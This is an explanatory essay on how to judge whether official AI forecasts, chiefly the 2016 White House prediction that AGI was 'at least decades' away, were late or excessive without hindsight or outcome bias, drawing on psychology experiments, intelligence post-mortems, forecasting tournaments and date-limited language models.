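# Judging whether an official AI forecast was late or excessive without hindsight bias

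## What officials forecast, and the two complaints against them

An official AI forecast is a statement by a government or public body about what artificial intelligence will be able to do and when. Some critics complain that governments were too slow to take artificial general intelligence (AGI) seriously, meaning roughly a machine that can match a person at any mental task. Another complaint is that governments have since overcorrected and now repeat the AI industry's hype as fact. Either complaint may be right about some officials and wrong about others. A fair test can use only what those officials could have known at the time, because people who know how things turned out tend to overrate how foreseeable it was.

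People inside government make both complaints. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. Of these, 87 percent were current or former government employees. Asked about the biggest gap in the community's understanding of AI, respondents most often said that their colleagues underestimate its pace. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others complained that policymakers cannot tell promotion from technical reality, so they rely on vendors' claims. One thought the community overestimates AI in some areas and underestimates it in others. The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, so the sample probably leans towards people who already take AI seriously. The survey is good evidence that officials make both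 complaints, but it does not reliably measure how many make each.

Foreign policy experts lean heavily towards the complaint of lateness. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), almost all of the 350 respondents agreed that governments are failing to keep pace with AI. That complaint is broader than bad forecasting, because a government can see a technology coming and still legislate slowly.

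By late 2026, senior officials in Britain and the United States were treating very capable AI as a present concern. In September the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks the leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). In October US President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He read out part of a letter, dated the previous day, from the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced models. The institute's staff wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believe AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (quoted in The Straits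 Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The passage Burnham read out contains no date or probability. For dates, we have to rely on a survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in which practitioners answered as individuals. Their median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems was 2032, and 80 percent expected them by 2035.

### What counts as AGI

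*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2016 by the Obama White House's National Science and Technology Council, contains the definition that matters most for judging past forecasts. It defines General AI, or AGI, as a notional future system whose apparently intelligent behaviour is "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". It contrasts this with narrow AI, meaning systems for particular uses such as translation, strategic games or image recognition.

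This standard is demanding because "the full range" means that one lasting gap is enough to exclude a system, however well it does elsewhere. The definition is also too vague for a reviewer to tell whether "a person" means an ordinary adult or the best specialist in each subject, or whether tasks that need a body count as cognitive. Some researchers the government consulted evidently thought physical work was relevant, since one milestone on the way to AGI in the council's report is a robot that can do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.

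Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used a similar but not identical test, "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". They noted that their respondents' dates were close to those of professional forecasters, citing among other things a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first "weakly general" AI system, which, judging by its name, is a lower standard. Two groups who give the same year for different events are not agreeing, and a reviewer who misses this can mistakenly make an official look isolated or vindicated. A few of the survey's respondents rejected AGI altogether as a concept for making policy. That view does not help in judging a forecast that officials made in those terms, though it may be sensible in 2026. The 2016 forecast should be judged by the definition written in it.

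### Forecasts, reports of opinion, plans and decisions

Official documents about future AI contain at least four kinds of statement, and each kind can fail in a different way. Critics often treat them all as predictions.

A forecast is a claim that something will or will not happen by a certain time. For example, in the cover letter to the 2016 report, John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the US Chief Technology Officer, wrote that it was "very unlikely" that machines would show broadly applicable intelligence comparable to that of humans "in the next 20 years".

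A report of expert opinion is wrong if the experts did not hold that opinion, and a reviewer can check that without waiting to see what AI does. Reporting and forecasting are easy to confuse. Six weeks after the White House report appeared, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to a comparison in it between the promise of AI and the effects of mobile computing. He thought the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain were better comparisons. But he conceded that the White House had only said that "many" people made the mobile comparison, and he suspected its staff of choosing it to avoid alarming the public. Hibbard made his complaint in November 2016, so hindsight cannot explain it.

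A planning assumption is a future that a government prepares for without saying that it is the most likely one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the country should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to The Straits Times. The centre will not have been wrong if no attack comes in that time. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 takes a similar approach. It describes how AI systems might come to do most or all of the work of building their successors, and adds that the pace is uncertain and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. Governments that plan this way often look for measures that are worth taking whatever happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) covers a September 2025 forum in the US Capitol, where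 policymakers discussed warning signs of AGI and "no-regrets" actions against its risks, which they could do without expecting AGI soon.

A policy decision commits a government to do something. Trump's decision to create the Super Intelligence Force is an example. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reported that the Director of National Intelligence would lead it, and Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, noted that it has no statutory authority. Whether it was a good idea depends on what it costs and what it can achieve. Its creation is weak evidence about when anyone in the White House expects superintelligence, because a president might set up such a body whether the chance of superintelligence seemed to be 5 percent or 50 percent.

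A single document can contain all four kinds. The 2016 report also took a position on what the government should do about AGI, and that position could be sound even if the forecast was poor. Judging the European Commission President's May 2025 statement, which critics attacked as hype, requires the same sorting first.

### Restating the 2016 forecast

After finding a forecast, a reviewer rewrites it as a claim that could prove true or false, specifying who made it, what event it concerns, by when, and with what probability. The sentence Burnham quoted has an author and, loosely, an event. It may be a good warning, but no outcome could prove it wrong, because it only says the event "could" happen and gives no deadline.

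The White House report states that "General AI will not be achieved for at least decades". The council presented this as the current consensus of private-sector experts and added that its own Committee on Technology agreed. The sentence therefore contains both a report of what experts thought in 2016 and a forecast by a government committee.

The report about experts is already open to checking, and it looks shakier than the word "consensus" suggests. In footnote 14 the authors wrote that expert opinion on the expected arrival of AGI "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". The year 2030 was only fourteen years off. Later in the report they cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought AGI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. Some arithmetic shows how far that is from the cover letter. Take a researcher who gives AGI exactly even odds by 2040 and spreads the chance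 evenly over the 24 years from 2016. The share that falls in the first 20 years is

$$0.5 \times \frac{20}{24} \approx 0.42.$$

If the researcher instead thinks the chance grows with the square of the time elapsed, so that most of it falls towards the end, the figure is still about 35 percent. Neither figure fits the words "very unlikely". In the council's defence, it attributed the consensus specifically to private-sector experts, and it called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain". But a reader in 2016 could see from the report itself that informed people disagreed.

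The council's definition of AGI is adequate for the event, but it needs a rule for deciding when AGI has been achieved. "Achieved" could mean that a system exists in some laboratory, or that outsiders have seen it work. The authors noted that monitoring progress might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive. A practical rule is to date the event from the first public demonstration, and to revisit the verdict if an earlier secret system comes to light.

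"At least" makes the forecast a lower limit. It rules out AGI before a certain date but gives no opinion about how long after that date AGI will come. Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016) dropped the qualifier the day the forecast came out, reporting that general-intelligence systems "are decades away", which sounds like an estimate of when AGI will come. If AGI took three centuries, "decades away" would look badly wrong, but "at least decades" would still be correct. "Decades" is plural, so it naturally means at least two, and Holdren and Smith's "20 years" supports that reading. Counting two decades from October 2016 puts the limit at October 2036.

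In other words, the Committee on Technology expected that no publicly demonstrated AI system would match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks before October 2036. As of December 2026, just over half of the forecast period has passed.

### What can be said in December 2026

AGI has not arrived by the council's definition. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list limits that remained in 2026, including forgetting earlier tasks after training on new data and unreliable performance in complex environments. According to the AI Security Institute, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The literal forecast has therefore been neither refuted nor confirmed. A demonstration of AGI next month would refute it, while confirming it would take another ten years without AGI.

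The answer changes completely if AGI is defined more loosely, as a single system that performs at a human level over a wide range of intellectual work, with some gaps allowed. A critic can then reasonably argue that the systems of 2026 already qualify, and that AGI arrived a decade earlier than the committee's forecast allowed. The critic may use that definition for other purposes, but it doesn't show that the 2016 report was wrong, because the report made no forecast about AGI in that sense.

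How one interprets "decades" matters about as much. The table below uses the council's definition with two possible arrival dates, 2032 (the median guess in the 2026 survey of practitioners) and 2040 (the year in the survey the council cited).

| Reading of "at least decades" | No AGI before | Status in December 2026 | If AGI arrives in 2032 | If AGI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than one decade | October 2026 | Came true | Came true | Came true |
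| At least two decades | October 2036 | Open | Proves false | Proves true |
| At least three decades | October 2046 | Open | Proves false | Proves false |

The middle row is the fair reading here, based on the cover letter. The top row's reading is too generous to the committee, and the bottom row's is harsher than the committee's words require. Because someone could defend or attack the report just by picking a row, a reviewer should choose a reading first and give a reason for it.

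The council also passed on researchers' suggestions for milestones that might show AGI approaching. Besides the housecleaning robot, they included a single method that could do work which previously needed several, and progress in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another. For example, a model might learn to translate English into Spanish and then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or writing poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all of this with one general method. Passing a milestone gives officials a reason to revise a forecast about 2036, though it does not refute the forecast. The council recommended that a government subcommittee keep the list of milestones up to date and report on it regularly to senior officials.

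### When the official gave no probability

While the outcome is still open, a reviewer can judge how confident the officials were and whether they had grounds for that confidence. Their confidence is hard to judge because the committee's sentence, which says AGI "will not be achieved", gives no probability. Reading it literally, as a zero chance, would be uncharitable and would conflict with footnote 14, which cites as experts people who expect AGI in 2030. Those people presumably put the odds of AGI by then at about even, so the committee can hardly have thought it impossible.

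It is better to look for the nearest words from the same source, which here are Holdren and Smith's "very unlikely". One reader will take that phrase to mean 2 percent and another 15, so the reviewer should judge the complaint using both figures. If the evidence of 2016 justified a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036, officials who meant 15 percent were slightly too high, while officials who meant 2 percent were too low by a factor of five. The complaint of lateness then depends on a figure that nobody wrote down, and the reviewer should say that the wording cannot decide it. If the evidence justified 40 percent, both readings are much too low, and the complaint holds either way.

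Even if AGI arrived in 2032, we would still need to work out what probability the official had meant. Things with a 15 percent chance happen about one time in seven, so an official who meant 15 percent might simply have been unlucky, but one who meant zero would have been wrong, and would have been overconfident even if AGI had not arrived.

The council had some reason to discount early dates. In footnote 14 it recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, but that took 40 years. In footnote 45 it cited a review of 95 predictions of AGI made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put AGI about 20 years ahead. But in the same footnote it also cited a large review of technology forecasting, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding counts against confident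 forecasts of late dates as much as early ones, and the council's own forecast reached 20 years ahead.

Not every reader at the time thought the council had been dismissive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, works on the risks of AGI and so had reason to object. In *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), it quoted the passage about "at least decades" and called the report "very promising". Its staff were pleased that the government had acknowledged the discussion of AI risk and recommended research on longer-term capabilities.

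Officials could spare later reviewers most of this reconstruction by stating how likely they think AGI is by particular years. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked each respondent for the years by which AGI had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of having arrived. If the committee had answered the same question in 2016, reviewers could tell from its 10 percent year alone whether "at least decades" meant that AGI by 2036 was a remote possibility or one worth watching for.

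## How knowing the outcome distorts the verdict

Anyone who reviews the White House's 2016 forecast today knows about large language models, but the officials who wrote it did not. Knowing what happened later can distort a reviewer's verdict in two ways. Suppose the evidence in 2016 justified a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and AGI then arrives in 2032. In 2033, one reviewer rereads the 2016 evidence and concludes that it justified a 30 percent chance. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. A second reviewer accepts that 10 percent was right, but still calls the government's decision not to prepare a bad one because AGI came. This is outcome bias, the tendency to judge the quality of a decision by a result the decider could not have known.

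Poker players call outcome bias "resulting", a term the former professional player Annie Duke popularized in *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Someone who bets everything on a hand with an 80 percent chance of winning will lose one time in five. A player is resulting if they conclude from such a loss that the bet was a mistake.

Carefully reconstructing the evidence available in 2016 may give a reviewer the right probability for an event, but it won't remove the separate bias of blaming officials because an unlikely event happened.

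### Measuring hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff designed the first experiments on hindsight bias for his doctorate. He recalls in *Judgment and Decision Making* that Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study of Pearl Harbor was a strong influence. The study examined how people came to blame the local naval commander for missing signals that had been lost in noise before the attack.

In the main experiment of *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975, reprinted 2003), 367 students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events and estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes. One passage described a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the passage. Others also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, and for most of them that sentence was false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British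 victory a 33.8 percent chance on average, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. A Gurkha victory, which never happened, got 21.3 percent from students told no outcome and 38.4 percent from those told the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in all 24 the students told an outcome gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. False outcomes had the same effect as true ones, so the students can't simply have been noticing clues that really pointed to the outcome.

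Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those given no ending rated it at 4.28. A reviewer of AI papers from 2016 faces the same risk, since the papers that led to today's systems now look like the important ones.

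Fischhoff also expressed the effect in odds. On average, reporting an outcome multiplied its odds by 1.96. Applied to the 10 percent example, that gives

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times 1.96 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 0.18.$$

A reviewer with average hindsight bias would therefore think the evidence had justified 18 percent, and would find officials who said 10 percent much too complacent. The multiplier ranged from 1.2 to 3.5 and tended to be larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand. At 3.5, the reviewer's figure would be 28 percent. The students were reading short passages about distant events, so these figures illustrate the size of the problem but can't serve as a correction factor. They do suggest that hindsight bias especially distorts judgments of forecasts that called something "very unlikely".

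Two further experiments, with 80 and 94 students, tested whether people can set the knowledge aside when asked to.

| Task for students who knew an "outcome" | Comparisons in which they rated it likelier than students who knew none | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Say how likely it was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| Answer as they would have without knowing it | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| Guess the answers of students who did not know it | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

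Someone reviewing an old official forecast has almost exactly the job of guessing what other people thought when they didn't know the outcome. The students who tried this removed only about a fifth of the hindsight bias, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, repeating the second experiment with 890 people and finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure is a 2024 study by Pinto, which also looked at depressive symptoms and reports its result in nearly the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may well describe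 the same data.

Meta-analyses are a better guide than any one replication. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 252 effects from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size means a typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more likely than do about 65 percent of people who don't. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, or roughly 0.35 on the same scale, and called the effect small. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions. Because the bias is real but modest on average, a reviewer shouldn't attribute every harsh verdict on officials to it.

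Hindsight bias also varies in direction. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable after they learned it, even though their memory of what they had expected shifted towards it. A reviewer therefore can't correct for hindsight bias by subtracting a standard amount from every probability.

### Outcome bias when the odds are known

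Fischhoff's students could disagree about the chance of a Gurkha victory in 1814, because nobody can say for certain what it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, avoided this problem by stating the odds. In their first study, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of people who had the operation died from it. His physician went ahead with it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

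Across all matched pairs of cases, success added 0.70 points to the rating. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should have counted, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

Another of the studies used gambles, so students couldn't suspect that the person deciding knew more than they did, as they might with a doctor. A man chose between a certain $200 and an 80 percent chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The result he had passed up also affected their ratings. They rated taking the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. This matters for judging governments, because complaints of lateness are mostly about what governments didn't do.

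Even people who disapprove of judging decisions by their outcomes can do it. Baron and Hershey suspected that an outcome draws attention to the arguments that fit it, so that a death on the operating table makes the risk of death look like the decisive consideration. They found signs of this shift in attention in some sets of cases and none in others, and concluded that it could explain only part of the effect.

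The first study had only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance and repeated it online with 692 people, as reported in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They used only the bypass case, and each participant saw one version of it, in which either the patient or the physician made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed. Success raised the ratings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original study. Among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64.

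The change in design probably explains much of the increase. The original students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it. Real reviewers are more like the 692 participants, because they see only one outcome and can't compare it with a version in which the same decision turned out well.

### A city, a bridge and a flood

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested the biases on something close to a government decision. In their scenario, a city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch its drawbridge through the winter, when ice or debris could lodge beneath it and flood the land upstream. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the expense was worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

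Seventy-six Stanford students listened to half an hour of recorded testimony with slides. For 25 of them, the testimony was presented as a planning hearing, held before anything had happened. The other 51 heard nearly the same testimony as a trial, in which the city had decided against hiring the operator, a flood had followed, and a bakery was suing. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city decided. In the hearing, 24 percent wanted to hire the operator, while in the trial, 57 percent held the city responsible for not hiring the operator, and those students also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood.

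The experiment has weaknesses. A hearing is about how likely something is and a trial is about whom to blame, so the setting itself may have made the answers differ. Many students also seem to have decided first whether the risk was above 10 percent and picked a number afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that people looking ahead may underrate things that have never happened, in which case the students at the hearing were the ones in error. The experiment shows that people judge differently before and after, but not who was right. Similarly, showing that a critic of the 2016 AI report has the benefit of hindsight doesn't show that the report was sound.

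### When an outcome is fair evidence

Ignoring outcomes altogether would also be a mistake. Baron and Hershey distinguish between information known only to the decision-maker, only to the judge, and to both. In their experiments, the students knew everything the physician knew, so they could learn nothing about the decision from its outcome. Outside a laboratory, the judge rarely has all the decision-maker's information, so a bad outcome is weak evidence of what the decision-maker knew or ignored. This evidence is more useful when the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge about that.

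Here is how much such a clue might be worth. Suppose a reviewer thinks a forecasting office equally likely to be careful or careless. Careful offices miss a major development 20 percent of the time, and careless ones 40 percent. After a miss, the chance that the office was careless is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.67.$$

The miss has raised the reviewer's suspicion from 50 to 67 percent, which is enough to justify asking for the file. Once the reviewer has the file and can follow the office's reasoning, the outcome gives no further reason for suspicion, and counting it again would be outcome bias. According to *Hindsight Evidence*, a *Columbia Law Review* article, judges sometimes acknowledge that an outcome is relevant, but they handle the question "in a scattershot fashion".

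Much of the evidence behind the 2016 report is public. Anyone can read the surveys the council cited and see that its experts' dates for AGI began at 2030. If AGI arrived in 2032, that would not help anyone judge whether "very unlikely" was a fair summary of those surveys. It might reasonably raise suspicion about anything still hidden, such as private briefings from AI companies.

Outcomes are also fair evidence about a long series of similar judgements. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where you learn a little from each card about the proportion of red ones. Suppose one official gave AGI by 2036 a 15 percent chance and another gave it 40 percent. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities for each outcome and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. If AGI arrives by then, the first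 official scores 1.445 and the second 0.72. If it doesn't, they score 0.045 and 0.32. A single outcome therefore determines which official scores better, even if the other read the evidence better. Over a hundred questions, this kind of luck mostly evens out.

### Accountability for results

Psychologists have tended to advise organisations to hold people accountable for how they think, and to be wary of judging them by results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested that advice in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, using a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Over ten months, 1,850 volunteers could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. All of them received the same training, and the organisers randomly assigned them to groups that were judged differently. One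 group was judged on accuracy alone. Another was judged on process, which the organisers scored partly from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as frequent updating, and partly from other forecasters' ratings of the written reasons for each forecast. A third group's score combined accuracy and process.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and calculated a Brier score, where lower is better. The group accountable for accuracy scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened over the months. Another group, which wasn't held accountable for anything, scored 0.411, but the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random, so that comparison is weaker.

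Process accountability did have an advantage. Raters changed their own forecast 10.6 percent of the time after reading a written justification from the process group, against 8.2 percent for the accuracy group. About 85 percent of all these changes were improvements. An office whose main job is to inform ministers might value this advantage more than a slightly better score.

The tournament result doesn't justify judging a one-off forecast of AGI by its outcome. The tournament had many questions that closed within months, and forecasters regularly learned how they had done, whereas the 2016 committee made one forecast with a horizon of 20 years. To get the benefit, a government could have its officials forecast many nearer events, such as what AI systems will be able to do in a year's time, and publish the scores. For the distant forecast, reviewers can only judge the process.

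### Why official inquiries fall into the same trap

A government normally sets up an inquiry because something has gone wrong, so the outcome shapes the inquiry from the start. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, often called the Chilcot Report, examined the decision to invade Iraq in 2003, and its members said several times that their criticisms did not rest on hindsight. The political scientist Robert Jervis (2017) replied in *The mother of all post-mortems* that in a fundamental sense the whole enterprise "is and must be built on hindsight", since it existed only because of wide agreement that the war had been unnecessary and had failed.

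Jervis imagined how people would have reacted if Saddam Hussein had turned out to have active weapons programmes. Few would have cared that intelligence agencies had been too certain or had exaggerated the reliability of their sources, and Tony Blair's short cuts around normal procedure would have looked like an ordinary way to handle a crisis. Jervis compared this with NATO's intervention in Kosovo. Its legality was also questionable, but the British were largely untroubled by that, and most people thought the intervention had turned out fairly well.

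Jervis criticizes British and American intelligence for not revising their estimates in the last month before the war, when Saddam was cooperating with the weapons inspectors and they were finding nothing. This criticism is fair because an observer could have made it in March 2003, before anyone knew how the war would go.

Hindsight bias begins before an inquiry opens. Jervis (2022) observed in *Why postmortems fail* that after a disaster, people immediately demand to know which warning signs were missed and why nobody connected the dots. People who ask this assume that there were dots to connect. Fear of repeating one error can also encourage the opposite one. Jervis thought that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made leaders less tolerant of risk before the invasion of Iraq.

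Studying only failures creates a separate, logical problem. In his introduction to *Roundtable 10-15*, a scholarly discussion of intelligence, Jervis pointed out that almost all studies of intelligence failure look at failures without comparing them with successes. Suppose an inquiry examines ten technologies that governments failed to see coming and finds that officials had relied on a consensus of industry experts in nine cases. If officials had also relied on that kind of consensus in nine out of ten correct forecasts, that reliance does not explain the failures. The 2016 committee relied on private-sector experts, and whether that was a fault depends partly on how accurate such experts usually are.

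*Preserving Central Intelligence*, a paper on the CIA's website, recommends reviewing operations that succeed as well as those that fail, because success can hide poor procedure.

### Safeguards that people can use

Warning reviewers about hindsight is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't work. In the flood experiment, the judge reminded half of the trial group that hindsight "is always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Of those students, 56 percent held the city responsible, compared with 58 percent of those who heard no reminder. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concluded that warnings have "no discernible effect". Kamin and Rachlinski summarise other experiments in which rewards for unbiased answers did not help either.

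Arguing for the opposite outcome has somewhat better support. Kamin and Rachlinski describe earlier studies that asked participants to give reasons why another outcome might have occurred, or to list the facts that favoured it. Those exercises reduced the bias, though no known method removed it. The flood trial only asked students to imagine alternatives, which may be why it failed. However, Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, show less of it. Writing out the other side is still worth doing because it takes little effort. For the 2016 forecast, a reviewer would use documents from the time to write a case for AGI before 2036 and a case against it, and only then settle on a probability.

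The order in which a reviewer works may also matter. In an experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants judged the same events both with hindsight and as if they didn't know the outcome. Two weeks later, they again tried to judge the events as if they didn't know. Those who had ended the first session with the hindsight judgement gave the true outcome an average probability of 63 percent, compared with 54 percent for those who had ended with the foresight judgement. A reviewer might therefore reconstruct the officials' view just before writing the verdict.

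Using judges who don't know the outcome addresses the cause of the bias directly. Legal scholars have proposed splitting negligence trials so that one jury decides whether the defendant behaved reasonably without hearing what happened next. Kamin and Rachlinski thought this might be the only way to eradicate the bias, but they saw enormous practical difficulties, including that jurors can guess there was an accident because otherwise there would be no trial. Their own experiment suggests how much difference such judges could make. Students at the planning hearing, who didn't know the outcome, were less than half as likely to want the precaution as students who did.

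The difficulty is worse for AI because any qualified reviewer will have heard of large language models, even though nobody yet knows whether AGI will arrive by 2036. The closest substitute for a reviewer without that knowledge is someone who wrote at the time, as Bill Hibbard did six weeks after the White House report. This is one reason to compare officials with informed contemporaries.

Choosing cases before their outcomes are known addresses the other half of the problem, which Jervis found in studies of intelligence. The argument for it is mainly logical. If someone lists every official AI forecast made this year and commits to reviewing them all in 2031, the list will include forecasts that turn out well, and nobody can add a statement later because it has become embarrassing. The tournament that Chang and colleagues studied also fixed its questions in advance. It is too late to do this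 for statements from 2016 to 2023, because anyone who collects them now already knows which technology succeeded. A partial remedy is to choose statements by a rule that ignores their content, such as taking every published AI strategy from a named department, and to state the rule.

### Language models that stop at a date

Since at least 2024, researchers have been training language models only on text from before a chosen date, to approximate a reader who doesn't know the outcome. In principle, a reviewer could give such a model the evidence available in October 2016 and ask how likely AGI looked.

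Telling an ordinary model to forget what happened later is no substitute. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) summarises earlier work in finance, in which models that predicted share returns could still benefit from later knowledge even when told not to use it. This resembles what happened with Fischhoff's students. Hiding names and other identifying details from the model reduces the problem, but it can also remove meaning that the model needs.

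He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained models on only the text available at each point in time. They tested one by using it to predict the next day's share returns from financial news. Trading on its predictions gave about the same return for the risk taken as trading on those of leading models without that limit, so later knowledge gave the ordinary models little advantage in that test. The researchers cautioned that the size of the effect depends on the model and the task. Forecasting AI over 20 years is a very different task, because an ordinary model trained in 2026 has learned from many accounts of how AI developed after 2016.

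Later the same year the team produced versions that can answer questions in a chat. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes their performance as a conservative lower bound on how accurately someone could have forecast. If a model limited to 2016 finds strong signs of rapid progress in the text of 2016, the signs were there to be found, but a better reader might still have seen signs that the model missed. The models are also small. According to *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), existing families with yearly cut-offs from 2000 to 2024 have at most 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

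Later information can also get into a model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google", because the phrase was in the scans. That leak is harmless, but it shows that an old text can reach a training set with newer material attached. Even for ordinary modern models, the cutoff date that developers report can differ from the date when the model's knowledge effectively ends.

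Web search gives a model more ways to learn what happened after the cut-off date. Search engines can filter pages by date, but they usually use the date of first publication. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists how newer facts end up on such pages: live blogs keep growing, editors update old articles, and websites automatically add links to recent stories, so a page from 2016 can show a headline about ChatGPT in its margin. The paper's forecasting system therefore hides publication dates and uses a second language model to read each result and discard any that describes events after the cut-off.

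Some information belongs to the earlier period but became public only later. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) counts the later disclosure of a secret event as a leak, even if the event came before the cut-off. This matters for AI because a company may announce a result months after achieving it, and until then the only officials who know about it are those the company has briefed. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) requires the forecaster to list every fact it relies on, with the date each first became public, and to leave out any fact whose date is in doubt. The same rule would suit human reviewers just as well.

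Restricting a model to text from 2016 and earlier cannot remove hindsight from a question that contains the answer. A reviewer who asks such a model whether larger language models trained on more text might lead to AGI has used knowledge from 2026 to pick one idea out of the many that researchers were pursuing in 2016. It would be fairer to ask which lines of research looked most likely to lead to AGI, and how soon.

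## What evidence existed at each date from 2016 to early 2023

To judge how near AGI looked in 2016, a reviewer has to collect what researchers had published by then and what else officials knew. That includes findings that later proved misleading, because officials had no way to tell at the time which findings would hold up.

### Rules for rebuilding the record

Research findings can take years to reach ministers, and many never do. A reviewer should therefore ask four things about each piece of evidence: when it became public, what specialists made of it then, whether it reached officials, and whether anyone in government could interpret it. The answers show who, if anyone, was at fault. Officials can't be blamed for missing a result that a company kept secret. If specialists misread a published result, officials who followed them made a reasonable mistake. If specialists understood it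 but officials never heard of it, the government was bad at gathering information. If officials heard of it but had nobody who could explain it, the government had failed to hire people with the right expertise.

The record for 2016 is unusually clear about whether evidence reached officials. In May of that year, the National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI, partly to watch for important milestones. Ed Felten, a computer scientist, was one of its chairs, and the CIA, the National Security Agency and more than a dozen other agencies had representatives on it. The White House also co-hosted five public workshops and received 161 responses to a request for information. A reviewer can fairly assume that whatever American specialists were openly discussing in mid-2016 was available to the subcommittee. For a technical paper from 2017 or 2020, the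 reviewer needs further evidence, such as a briefing note, citation or meeting record, before concluding that it reached anyone in office.

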